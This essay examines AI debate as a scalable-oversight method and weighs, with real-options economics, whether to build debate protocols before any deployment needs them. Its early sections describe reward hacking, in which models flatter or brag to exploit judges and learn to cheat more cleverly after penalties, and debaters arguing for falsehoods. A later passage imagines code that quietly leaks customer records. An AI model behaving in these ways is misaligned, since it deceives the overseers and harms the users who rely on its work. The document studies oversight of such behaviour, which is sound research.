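# The option value of building AI debate protocols before any deployment needs them

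## AI debate and the question of when to build it

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on work that people cannot check directly. Two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, who decides which side made the better case. The idea comes from *AI safety via debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI. Debate is one of several methods, known as scalable oversight, meant to keep supervision accurate when the supervised system is more capable than its supervisor.

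No leading AI company has publicly documented that it relies on debate in a deployed system, but several groups are developing it. This raises the question of whether to get a supervision method working before any deployment needs it. Building early takes researchers' time and computing power, and the need may never arise, or another method may meet it. Waiting saves those resources, but if the need does arise, it could leave a company with a capable system and no way to supervise it. The company would then have to hold the system back or run it unsupervised.

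Some of the people doing this research are worried about being late. Sequent, a nonprofit formed by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the startup Timaeus, said in its launch statement that artificial superintelligence may arrive within a few years and that it is unclear whether the means of aligning it will be ready by then (quoted in Clark 2026, *Import AI 461*). Sequent, since renamed Resolution, has $160 million to spend on alignment research, according to its *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Debate will get only some of that money. Irving, now Resolution's chief scientist, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026 that scalable oversight is one of six areas the organisation is starting with.

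### Training by feedback, and where it weakens

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then adjust it by reinforcement learning. The model produces an output, the output gets a score called the reward, and an algorithm changes the model to make high-scoring kinds of output more likely. What the model learns at this stage depends on where the reward comes from.

With human feedback, people rate or compare outputs. Human time is expensive, so developers commonly train another model to predict the ratings and use its predictions as the reward. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the people with a language model as the judge. For some tasks, a program can compute automatically verifiable rewards without any judgment, by comparing a final answer with a known one or running code against tests.

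Irving and his co-authors sorted tasks by how much a supervisor can contribute. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image. A person cannot perform others, such as a simulated robot's backflip, but can recognise when they are done well. For a third group, the supervisor cannot tell whether a finished answer is right. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives the example of a long report on public policy or scientific experiments, which someone who does not understand the science has no good way to score. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) formalises this difficulty as a function that encodes what people really want and is hard for people to compute but easy for an AI.

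Training continues even when the supervisor can no longer follow the model's work. The supervisor then gives some wrong scores, and the model learns from those too. The result is reward hacking, in which a model earns high reward by exploiting errors in the reward signal instead of doing the task well. Flattery and bragging are familiar examples, because judges tend to overrate both. Irving compares this to training a program to play the board game Go against one opponent of fixed strength. The program becomes good at beating that opponent but bad at Go. He says the same thing happens to him, a decent amateur, when he plays too many weak players.

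An experimenter who wants to observe reward hacking needs to know the right answers and keep them out of training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind did this with competition-style mathematics problems, training one model on the verdicts of a weaker one. Under plain RLAIF, the reward kept rising, but the share of correct solutions fell after an early gain, and the judge's verdicts became less and less accurate. The team could see when correctness peaked and could have stopped training there, but nobody has a curve showing that peak for open-ended research or the summary of a very long document.

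Punishing exploits when they surface is of limited help. Christiano and Wiblin (2026) report in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and that no available fix is yet dependable.

### One debate, step by step

Debate changes what the judge sees before scoring. In the simplest version that Kenton and colleagues trained, one model plays two roles, Alice and Bob, under different instructions. A toy problem, far easier than theirs, is enough to show how this works. How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or by 5?

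Alice answers first. Suppose she writes that 50 of the numbers are divisible by 2 and 20 by 5, so the total is 70. A hurried judge might accept this. Bob, the critic, then points out that 10 and every other multiple of 10 are divisible by both 2 and 5, so Alice has counted ten numbers twice and the answer is 60. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and votes on whether Alice's final answer is correct. It can reject her answer without solving the problem itself, by checking that she counted 10 twice.

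In this experiment, the judge votes eight times on each debate. Alice's reward is the share of votes she wins, and Bob's is the remainder. If two of the eight votes favour Alice, she receives 0.25 and Bob receives 0.75. The training algorithm then makes solutions like Alice's less likely and critiques like Bob's more likely. Over many thousands of debates, Alice does best by writing solutions that hold up under hostile criticism, at least as long as Bob can win only by finding real faults. In a longer version, Alice can give a rebuttal before the judge votes.

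The 2018 proposal was designed for a human judge and many more turns. Both debaters see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge picks the debater who said the most true and useful things. The debate is zero-sum. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped the debate a turn earlier would have chosen differently, so it continues until one debater has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. If Alice switched to Hawaii halfway through, she would lose, because she would be conceding that Alaska was not the best answer.

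A debate of this kind follows one line of argument through a tree of possible points and replies that is too large for anyone to read. If both debaters are strong and each picks the most damaging reply available, the line they follow is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, one game between two professionals is evidence about which of them is better, even for a spectator who could not have judged the moves.

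### The hope that lies are easier to refute than to defend

All of this depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The rules tend to favor the honest debater, since a liar has to defend every part of a false story while the opponent needs to refute only one.

Counting prime numbers is a simple example of the mechanism. Alice claims to know how many primes there are below a billion. Bob thinks her figure is false, and the judge can only add, subtract and test whether a single number is prime. Alice must also say how many of those primes lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about thirty splits, the dispute is about one number, which the judge tests. Alice can win only by giving the true total at the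 start. "AI Safety via Debate" generalises this with a result from complexity theory that a judge limited to quick calculations can, given perfect debaters and enough turns, settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which is thought to extend far beyond the problems whose answers such a judge could check alone. The paper calls this an analogy, and the result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

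"AI Safety via Debate" reports a small experiment in which an image classifier had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. With random pixels it was right 59.4% of the time. When two debaters, one honest and one assigned to lie, took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, it was right 88.9% of the time. The gain was large, but the setting was very favorable. The liar could pick misleading pixels but could not fake one, and the debate used no words.

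Arguments in words are less suited to debate, and Irving and his co-authors listed reasons to worry. People may believe whatever they want to hear, or fail to follow the point that decides a debate. Two debaters might trace a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long to a single inference, and that inference might still use concepts the judge has never met. The slides for *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, give an example that is easier to judge. One debater claims to be able to reverse the cryptographic function behind Bitcoin and defends the claim in invented jargon. The opponent keeps pressing until the claimant has to hand over the program, which does not work. The judge does not need to understand any of the jargon. How many real disputes end in something so easy to test is an empirical question, as Irving and his co-authors said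 of their claim in general.

### A reward, a check, and a different thing with the same name

In the original plan, debates take place during training, and users see only the finished model's answers. Debate can also be used to check a particular output, with two models arguing over it before a judge who decides whether to accept it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that much research on scalable oversight concerns training signals, whereas the overseer of a deployed system is often one person facing one model's answer. Researchers call an arrangement in which a single AI argues for an answer without an opponent "consultancy", and they usually use it as the baseline for evaluating debate.

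*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested debate by having two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argue opposite sides of 100 scientific and technical claims for three rounds. According to El Cronista's *Investigación de la UBA*, human judges chose the true side 41.3% of the time before the debates and 57.6% afterwards, while AI judges showed no general gain. The human judges began below the 50% expected from guessing and finished somewhat above it. The debates evidently corrected many false beliefs, but the judges were still too inaccurate to rely on.

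Whether debate is used as a reward or a check affects when it must be built. A reward has to be ready before the training run that uses it, and according to the 2018 paper, a model's behaviour and incentives are difficult to fix after training. A check can be added to an existing model, but a good check needs skilled debaters, and training them may require debate rewards.

Neither use has much to do with the "multi-agent debate" in many papers on language models, where several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. The aim is for the group to be right more often than one copy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which does concern oversight, cites an influential example from 2023, *Improving factuality and reasoning in language models through multiagent debate*. Multi-agent debate can raise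 accuracy, but it is not designed to let a weaker judge supervise a stronger model that may be arguing for something false.

### Where use stands

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) states that there is no documented case of frontier AI laboratories using scalable oversight protocols, which include debate, in production. No later publication appears to contradict this, but laboratories publish little about how they train their models, so there may be undocumented uses. Irving told 80,000 Hours that some version of scalable oversight is part of the leading companies' plans. He also believes, though he isn't certain, that they already train models against the critiques of other copies. That would be closer to RLAIF than to debate, unless a second model is rewarded for winning the argument.

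The method is also unfinished. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the evidence for debate as mainly theoretical and calls it premature to rank oversight methods for agents in production. The DeepMind training runs do provide empirical evidence, but so far only about mathematics. Irving says that current models manage only a couple of turns of back-and-forth before their accuracy decays. Theorists were still publishing new rules for debate in October 2026, including *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026). *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show to call a debate-trained system safe, and concludes that nobody could yet make that argument strongly.

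So building debate early means paying to finish it, and whether that is worthwhile depends on three quantities. The first is the probability of a deployment whose work neither automatic tests nor unaided judges can check at acceptable cost. The second is the lead time from the start of serious development to a method that a deployment can rely on. In Irving's most likely case, superintelligence arrives in two to three years, so with a lead time of four years, waiting would mean not having debate when it was needed. The third is the probability that debate will be the right tool when the need comes, since the early spending would bring little benefit if debate didn't work or a cheaper method had overtaken it.

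## What is bought by building early

A company that develops debate protocols before it needs them is paying for the choice of whether to use them later. Economists call such a choice a real option, by analogy with financial options.

A call option on a share gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy the share at a fixed price until a certain date. Suppose the fixed price is $50 and the option costs $3. If the share rises to $70, the holder can buy it for $50 and come out $17 ahead. If the share never rises above $50, the holder lets the option lapse and loses the $3. *Model Risk in Real Option Valuation* (Alexander and Chen, 2018) traces the wider use of the idea to Myers, who described business opportunities as options in 1977.

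For debate, the price of the option is the cost of developing protocols, training debaters and preparing judges ahead of time. Exercising the option means using debate to train a model or oversee a deployed one, which takes extra computation and a judge's attention for every debated answer. The option lapses if no deployment ever needs debate, or if a better method is available when one does.

The analogy to a financial option is imperfect. A trader's option is a contract whose terms hold until it expires, but debate protocols might stop working as models change, so somebody may have to keep paying to maintain them. Once researchers publish a protocol, developers that paid nothing for the research can also use it. Each developer therefore has a reason to let somebody else pay, which may be part of why a nonprofit such as Resolution is doing this work.

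No market sets a price for the option to use debate. Alexander and Chen note that the value of an untraded option depends on the decision maker's own beliefs and tolerance for risk, so it can help rank opportunities but has no absolute accounting value. They also expect an option to be worth less if its holder can exercise it only occasionally, such as at monthly board meetings. Debate used as a training reward has this drawback, because a developer that misses the start of one training run may have to wait for the next.

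### Expected value and insurance

The simplest argument for building early is that it is expected to save more than it costs, compared with building later. If an early start has a 10% chance of preventing a loss of 200, and a later start would prevent none of it, the early start is worth 20 on average, and a company should be willing to spend up to 20 on it. It is worth less if a later start could prevent some of the same loss. If a company could wait until the need was obvious and still finish in time, building early would add nothing, however useful debate turned out to be.

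Insurance is different, because people buy it even when its expected value is negative. A homeowner might pay $500 a year against a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a $300,000 house. The expected loss is only $300, but losing the house would be more than a thousand times as bad as losing $300. Early work on debate is like insurance because it helps when things are going badly, such as when a company has a powerful system and no way to check its work. People who fear that outcome out of proportion to its expected harm would spend more to avoid it than the expected benefit.

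Building debate protocols early helps only if debate works, and it may fail on the systems that most need supervision. The early work is therefore more like buying a fire extinguisher that nobody has tried on a large fire than like buying insurance, which pays the homeowner whether or not anyone could have stopped the fire.

### Why uncertainty can be a reason to wait

In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied when to develop wild land if nobody yet knows how much people will value it as wilderness. Claude Henry analysed the same kind of decision that year. Nobody can restore the land once it is built on, so leaving it alone keeps both options open while people learn more. Arrow and Fisher concluded that development should go more slowly than it would if nobody expected to learn more. The OECD defines the "quasi-option value" they introduced as the value of the information gained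 by delaying an irreversible decision. It exists only if the future is uncertain, the decision is hard to undo and there is something to learn in the meantime.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's book *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994) applies similar reasoning to business. Suppose a mine costs 100 to open, and next year's metal price will make it worth either 180 or 60, with equal probability. Opening it today has an expected profit of 20. Waiting to learn the price, and opening the mine only if it is worth 180, has an expected profit of 40. The owner should wait, even though opening now would be profitable on average, because learning the price first is worth 20.

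Waiting can also mean losing income. If the mine would earn an extra 30 during the year of waiting, opening it now brings 50 and is the better choice. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke 1980) states the general rule that a firm should invest only when deferring the project would cost more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) examines how the option value in Dixit and Pindyck's book relates to the quasi-option value defined in 1974. In the mine example, quasi-option value is only the 20 that the news is worth, while Dixit and Pindyck's option value also accounts for the 30 lost by waiting.

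The usual mathematical model is by McDonald and Siegel (1986). As Al-Aradi, Cartea and Jaimungal (2018), in *Technical Uncertainty in Real Options with Learning*, present it, an investor chooses the date τ that makes the expected value of

e^(−ρτ) · max(0, V − I)

as large as possible. V is what the project is worth on that date, I is what it costs, and ρ is the discount rate. The maximum with zero is there because the investor may decline to invest. The solution is to wait until V divided by I reaches a threshold above 1. Sødal (2001), in *Entry, Exit and Scrapping Decisions with Investment Lags*, gives a rule for calculating it. With a 5% discount rate, no expected growth and 20% annual volatility, the threshold comes to about 1.86, so a project that costs 100 should be worth 186 before anyone invests in it.

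Research spending is irreversible, which is a serious argument against building debate early. If a company spends money on debate this year and finds out next year that automatic tests can handle all its deployments, it cannot get the money back. Waiting might also reveal that another method works better.

The argument weakens as time runs out. Al-Aradi and colleagues modelled an investor who gradually learns how much oil a reserve holds and must decide by a fixed date whether to extract it. The value of waiting to learn starts high and falls as the deadline approaches, because the investor has less time left to learn. *Now Or Never*, a paper on research projects with uncertain costs, describes the same decline for projects that must be finished by a fixed date.

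### What a company can learn only by starting

A company that waits might learn whether it will need debate, but somebody has to run experiments to find out whether debate works. Economists call this second kind of uncertainty technical uncertainty, and it can be a reason to start early.

Suppose finishing a project brings in 10. One version costs exactly 9, for a profit of 1. Another costs 1 to begin, after which the firm learns whether the remaining cost is 2 or 14, which are equally likely. Finishing still costs 9 on average, but the firm can stop after paying 1 if the remaining cost is 14, and will make 7 if it is 2. Its expected profit is 3, compared with 1 for the first version.

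*The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment, Hiring, and R&D* (Stein and Stone, 2013) reviews the work behind this result. Grossman and Shapiro showed in 1986 that firms prefer projects whose required effort is less certain. Pindyck concluded in 1993 that uncertainty would probably depress most large industrial investments, where the cost of materials and labour fluctuates, but could encourage research and development, where the main uncertainty is how difficult the project will be.

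A small initial investment can be worth making even if committing to the whole project at once would seem too risky. *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions*, by Majd and Pindyck (1987), models a construction programme as a series of spending decisions that the investor can adjust as news arrives. Debate research divides naturally into similar stages. A developer could test a protocol on problems with known answers before paying to train strong debaters or recruit expert judges.

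Experimental results can take a long time to arrive. Klein, Marlats and Menager (2026) cite a median of 7.3 years between the first human trial of a new drug and permission to sell it. Experiments on language models are much faster, but a company that waits until it urgently needs a result may be unable to get it in time at any price.

The word "option" can refer to two things here. A company starts with the option to invest in debate, and it gives that up by investing in exchange for the option to use debate. Dixit and Pindyck's advice to wait preserves the option to invest, while the case for building early depends on the value of being able to use debate.

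### When building takes years

In the simplest models, a firm can start earning as soon as it decides to invest. If it waits, it loses income at today's known prices, but it may avoid an investment that would have turned out badly. More uncertainty makes bad investments more likely or more costly and doesn't change the income lost by waiting, so it strengthens the case for waiting.

A long construction time changes this. Suppose again that the mine would earn 30 a year at today's prices, but that it takes several years to build. Waiting a year then costs the owner a year's profit at future prices. If that profit could be either 60 or 0, it still averages 30. If the future becomes more uncertain, so that the mine could make 90 or lose 30, the average is again 30. But the owner could close the mine rather than run it at a loss, so the possible outcomes become 90 and 0, and the added uncertainty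 raises the average cost of waiting to 45.

Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange built this effect into a full model in *Investment Lags* (1996). Their firm decides whether to start a project that will earn nothing until construction ends, and it can abandon the project if prices are low at that point. As Sødal explains, investing early acts as insurance against the profit the firm would lose while waiting for construction to finish. Bar-Ilan and Strange reported that, with a six-year lag, a firm facing moderate uncertainty should invest at a lower price than a firm that knows the future.

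That result came from a technical error. Bar-Ilan and Strange had confused the price's yearly volatility with its volatility over the whole lag, and Sødal redid the calculations. In the corrected model, a firm facing no uncertainty invests when the price reaches 1.025 times its production cost. With 20% annual volatility, it should wait until the price reaches 1.405 times cost if there is no lag, but only 1.145 times cost if the lag is six years. The lag therefore removes about two thirds of the extra margin that uncertainty adds.

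In the corrected model, more uncertainty can still hasten investment. With a six-year lag, the required price falls from 1.151 to 1.031 as annual volatility rises from about 14% to about 71%. But with that lag it never falls below 1.025, the required price under certainty. At the level of uncertainty that Bar-Ilan and Strange had called sufficient, it would fall below 1.025 only if the lag exceeded twelve years. So a long building time greatly weakens the case for waiting, but it makes uncertainty a reason to hurry only in some circumstances.

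Studies of electricity companies reach similar conclusions. *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* (Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello, 2000) models a utility that has to meet uncertain demand. Uncertainty delayed investment when a new plant took one year to build, but when it took eight, uncertainty made little difference and in plausible cases brought investment forward slightly. *Explicit investment rules with time-to-build and uncertainty* (Aid, Federico and colleagues, 2014) reports that in a later version of this model, a fivefold increase in uncertainty moved the investment threshold by only 1%.

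Aid and colleagues derived a rule that carries over well to debate. A utility should compare the capacity it has or is building with its best forecast of demand on the date a new plant would be ready, then allow for the cost of paying in advance and the risk of building too much. When construction takes a long time, misjudging the trend in demand does far more harm than misjudging how much demand fluctuates. If debate takes three years to develop, a company should likewise ask what it will be deploying in three years, and the lack of a need today is fairly weak evidence of what it will need then.

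Other models only partly support this argument. *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship* (Maoz, 2008) found that the usual advice still holds when lags are short. When the lag is long enough, some uncertainty encourages investment, but a great deal discourages it. *Implementation lag and the investment decision* (Sarkar and Zhang, 2013) found that a longer lag normally makes a firm more reluctant to invest, unless the project is growing fast enough or is easy enough to reverse. Debate research is reversible only in the sense that a developer can stop paying for it. If the developer would continue despite bad results, long building times are a much weaker reason to start early.

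Stein and Stone found evidence that uncertainty leads firms to cut capital investment, hiring and advertising but to spend more on research and development, which is consistent with the theories about long lags and technical uncertainty. They studied 3,965 listed US companies between 2001 and 2011 and used stock option prices to measure how uncertain investors were about each one. To separate cause from correlation, they relied on companies' differing exposure to energy and currency prices. Volatile oil prices, for example, create uncertainty for both airlines and refiners, although expensive oil hurts airlines and helps refiners.

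That finding is encouraging for early research but not settled. Czarnitzki and Toole found that German manufacturers did less research when sales of their recent products had been volatile, though Stein and Stone think lower expected returns might explain this. Firms that spend more on research when they are uncertain may also be making a mistake.

### A formula for the value of an early start

A simple formula puts these considerations together:

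value of early start = n · w · b · D · max(0, L − W) − (C_early − n · C_late)

The terms are as follows.

- n is the chance that a deployment will need debate.
- w is the chance that debate will work.
- b is the chance that no rival method will serve as well.
- D is the loss per year from lacking debate once a deployment needs it, net of what debate would cost to run.
- L is the lead time for debate, in years.
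- W is the warning time, from the first clear sign of a need to the date when the absence of debate starts to do harm.
- C_early is the cost of doing the work now, and C_late is the cost of doing it once the need appears.

A company that waits for the warning sign goes without debate for L − W years. If W is longer than L, the company finishes in time, so the formula takes the maximum with zero. Multiplying the delay by D gives the loss that an early start could prevent. Multiplying that loss by n, w and b allows for the chance that the early work will be useless.

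The bracket is the extra cost of starting early. An early starter pays C_early whatever happens, whereas a late starter pays C_late only if there is a need. If both costs equal C, the bracket is (1 − n) · C, which is what a company can expect to save by finding out whether there is a need before it spends anything. The formula therefore applies Bernanke's rule to debate, so starting early is worthwhile if the expected cost of delay exceeds what waiting would save.

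For illustration, let n be 0.5, w 0.4, b 0.5 and D 100, with a lead time of three years, a warning time of one year and a cost of 10 on either path. The three probabilities multiply to 0.1, so each year of avoided delay is worth 10. An early start avoids two years of delay and gains 20. Its extra cost is 10 − 0.5 · 10, or 5, so the net value is 15. The company breaks even if an early start avoids half a year of delay. If the lead time were only 1.25 years, the gain would be 2.5, and starting early would lose 2.5 overall.

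So in this example an early start is worthwhile even though it has a 90% chance of being useless. But the conclusion depends heavily on L − W. Halving any of the three probabilities would leave a positive net value, whereas a warning time as long as the lead time would eliminate the gain.

All this holds only if the early work finishes before the need arises. Suppose the harm begins two years from now, at the near end of Irving's most likely range for superintelligence. A company that starts today finishes in three years, one year late. A company that waits for the warning starts in a year and finishes two years late. The early start now avoids only one year of delay, so its net value drops from 15 to 5.

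Staging the spending makes building early more worthwhile. Suppose a perfect test of whether debate works costs 2, and the remaining 8 is worth spending only if the test succeeds. The expected cost is then 2 + 0.4 · 8, or 5.2, instead of 10. A late starter can stage its spending too, so it expects to pay 0.5 · 5.2, or 2.6. The extra cost of starting early falls from 5 to 2.6, and the net value with a three-year lead time rises to 17.4. With the lead time of 1.25 years, the company now almost breaks even.

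A company could also run the test early and then pause. Suppose the test takes one of the three years and the warning time is two years. Once the test succeeds, only two years of work remain, so the company can safely wait for the warning before doing the rest. This avoids the same year of delay as finishing everything early, at a lower extra cost. The company pays 2 for the test plus an expected 0.5 · 0.4 · 8, or 1.6, for the rest. The total of 3.6 is 1 more than the expected cost of starting late.

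| Illustrative case | Delay avoided (years) | Expected gain | Extra cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 3, W = 1 | 2 | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| L = 1.25, W = 1 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 5 | −2.5 |
| L = 3, W = 1, harm begins in two years | 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| L = 3, W = 1, staged | 2 | 20 | 2.6 | 17.4 |
| L = 1.25, W = 1, staged | 0.25 | 2.5 | 2.6 | −0.1 |
| L = 3, W = 2, staged, all work done early | 1 | 10 | 2.6 | 7.4 |
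| L = 3, W = 2, staged, only the test done early | 1 | 10 | 1 | 9 |

In these examples, building early is worthwhile until the remaining work would take no longer than the warning time. After that, a company is better off waiting to see whether the need is real. This holds only if the unfinished work stays usable, and it may not if the researchers leave or the models change.

### What the formula leaves out

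Multiplying n, w and b is safe only if each probability takes the others into account. So w should be the chance that debate works in situations where a deployment needs it. Those are likely to be hard cases, with capable debaters and arguments that judges struggle to follow. If debate works 40% of the time in general but only 20% of the time when a deployment needs it, the first example's gain falls from 20 to 10 and its net value from 15 to 5. Correlation can also increase the gain. A company might need debate because the alternatives have failed, in which case b could be 0.8, which would raise the original gain from 20 to 32.

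Uncertainty about the warning time raises the value of an early start. In the case with a lead time of 1.25 years, starting early lost 2.5. Suppose the warning time is instead equally likely to be zero or two years, which still averages one year. An early start then avoids 1.25 years of delay if there is no warning and none if there are two years of warning. The average is 0.625 years, worth 6.25, so the net value becomes +1.25. Putting average times into the formula understates the value of an early start because a long warning in one case cannot make up for the delay caused by having none in the other.

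The formula also slightly overstates the cost of waiting. It assumes a late starter pays C_late whenever there is a need, even if a rival method is available by then and makes debate unnecessary. A sensible company would check for one first. If it could tell whether debate was still necessary, its expected cost in the first example would be 0.5 · 0.5 · 10, or 2.5, and the net value of starting early would fall from 15 to 12.5. The late work might also cost less if researchers have better tools by then, or more if they have to rush.

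The harm from delay also isn't always proportional to its length. Holding a system back for two years might well do twice as much harm as holding it back for one. But if a company trains a dangerous model because debate was not ready for the training run, the damage may be much the same whether debate was a week late or a year late. The formula also treats a loss of 200 as twice as bad as a loss of 100, so it includes no premium for insurance. A larger D could account for that premium.

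Debate research might be useful even if no deployment ever depends on debate. A critic trained for debate could help people find mistakes in ordinary work, and a protocol too weak to rely on alone might still be a helpful extra check. Both benefits would add to the value of starting early, but the formula leaves them out because its only outcomes are that debate works or that it doesn't.

The work might also do harm. Training models to win arguments could make them better at persuading people of false things. A protocol that seems to work could also lead a company to deploy a system it would otherwise have held back. In that case, a faulty protocol would be worse than none. A 5% chance of such a deployment, with a loss of 300 if it happened, would cancel the net value of 15 in the first example.

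## Deployments that would need debate, and what they would ask of it

Building debate early makes sense as insurance if four things are true:

1. Developers will delegate hard-to-check tasks to AI.
2. Errors in that work will be costly, or will train AI systems to behave badly.
3. Existing supervision will miss too many of those errors.
4. Debate would catch enough of them to be worth its cost.

In the formula for the value of an early start, the first three premises determine n, the chance that a deployment will need debate. The fourth determines w, the chance that debate will work, and it depends on how good the protocols, debaters and judges turn out to be.

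A deployment needs debate only if it meets all of the first three conditions. An AI that writes poetry doesn't need it, because a bad poem harms nobody, even though poetry is hard to grade. An AI that runs a power station could do great harm, but it doesn't need debate either, because its operators would notice a blackout at once.

### What makes a task hard to check

A task is hard to check if neither an automatic test nor an unaided judge (one with no other AI system pointing out faults) can confirm its results with a reasonable amount of time and money.

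Difficult tasks don't always qualify. Anyone can check the proposed factors of a 600-digit number by multiplying them.

How much it is worth spending to check a result depends on the stakes and on how many results need checking. A company could pay three professors to spend a month on one important proof, but not on each of the hundred thousand proofs a model might write during training. So a task that people can check in deployment may be hard to check in training. In June 2025, the mathematician Terence Tao said of long proofs written during training that "you can't hire enough humans to grade those", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*.

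Even code with tests, which looks like the easiest case, can be hard to check for behavior nobody thought to test. If an AI writes a program to sort customer records by date, a thousand tests can show within seconds whether it sorts them correctly, but those tests would not reveal whether it also sends a copy of the records to a stranger.

A proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, is easier to trust because a computer can check every step, however long the proof is. A person still has to confirm that the theorem, as written in Lean, is the one they wanted. This can be difficult, but it is much less work than checking the proof by hand, since the theorem is usually much shorter.

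In October 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics. The Lean proof is about a million lines long. Five physicists assessed it in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). They write that a computer settles whether the proof is valid, but they found it harder to decide whether it proves the theorem OpenAI announced. OpenAI's original formal statement was slightly too weak, so the physicists wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. A blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, argues that the result still falls short because the official prize problem excludes the weak kind of existence OpenAI proved. Lean cannot settle that dispute because it is about what the theorem should say.

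The model also wrote a 1,147-page proof in ordinary mathematical language. The physicists accepted the Lean proof on 10 November but said they "do not claim to fully understand" the long one, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. On 25 November, they released their remaining material from OpenAI, marked as unassessed. A long informal proof is hard to check because no program can test it and experts might need months to read it.

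A research plan is hard to check for a different reason. If an AI recommends spending a year on one method of training safer models instead of another, following the plan will show whether the chosen method worked, but only after a year, and it won't show how well the other method would have done. Reading the plan more carefully might not help either, because a good plan may rest on a hunch that comes from experience rather than on small steps that someone could check, as in a long proof. Buhl and colleagues worry about this in their safety case sketch, since debate works by breaking an argument into steps.

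Judgements of value only partly fit the definition. If a hospital has to choose between extending the lives of a few older patients and treating infertility in many younger ones, an AI might estimate how many people each option would help. Those estimates have correct answers, even if they are hard to check. But people who agree on all the estimates might still disagree about what the hospital should do, and that question may have no correct answer. Debate could bring up considerations that people had missed, but without a correct answer, nobody could measure the judge's accuracy.

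### Mathematics on both sides of the line

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results and announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and a typical result took the equivalent of three hours of computation by ChatGPT Pro, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

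*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported four days later that about 42% of the main results, roughly 156 of the 372, came with complete Lean proofs. Only a human reader or another AI could check the other 216 or so. The paper added that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems, so even the 156 still needed some checking.

On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a single sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in advanced mathematics.

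People found problems in those 17 manuscripts, 2.4% of the collection, within a few days, so the true error rate could be much higher. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the results without Lean proofs.

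Poor writing can make even a correct proof hard to check. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the manuscripts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Melissa Lee of Monash University said a colleague could not understand the paper about one of his favourite problems.

Seven weeks after the release, experts had still not verified one of its most prominent results, a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture. According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times article, the number theorist Dongryul Kim said the proof had removed some technical difficulties from his own work, but he did not know whether anyone understood it. According to the same summary, a mathematician at Anthropic who had used the company's AI announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and researchers verified it within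 about a week. The Riemann hypothesis is among the most famous problems in mathematics, and experts are unlikely to give hundreds of more obscure results the same attention.

The manuscripts are good evidence that AI systems already produce hard-to-check work in large quantities, but weaker evidence that existing supervision fails. OpenAI described them as raw research data, so it may not have checked them as thoroughly as it could, and outside experts caught the sign error within a day. The manuscripts also do little to show that such errors do much harm. Mathematicians can usually wait for a proof to be verified before relying on it, and a mistake that invalidates three papers is not a disaster. Mathematics alone would therefore be a poor reason to build debate protocols before any deployment needs them.

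### The objection that more and more tasks become checkable

If tools for checking improve quickly enough, tasks that seem to need debate today might not need it by the time debate is ready. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* described the correctness of research-level proofs as hard to establish without expert review. By August, OpenAI had published ten new results with Lean proofs in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. In September, it announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. Mint reported that the company's model took 88 hours to find the solution and only 17 more to formalise and verify it.

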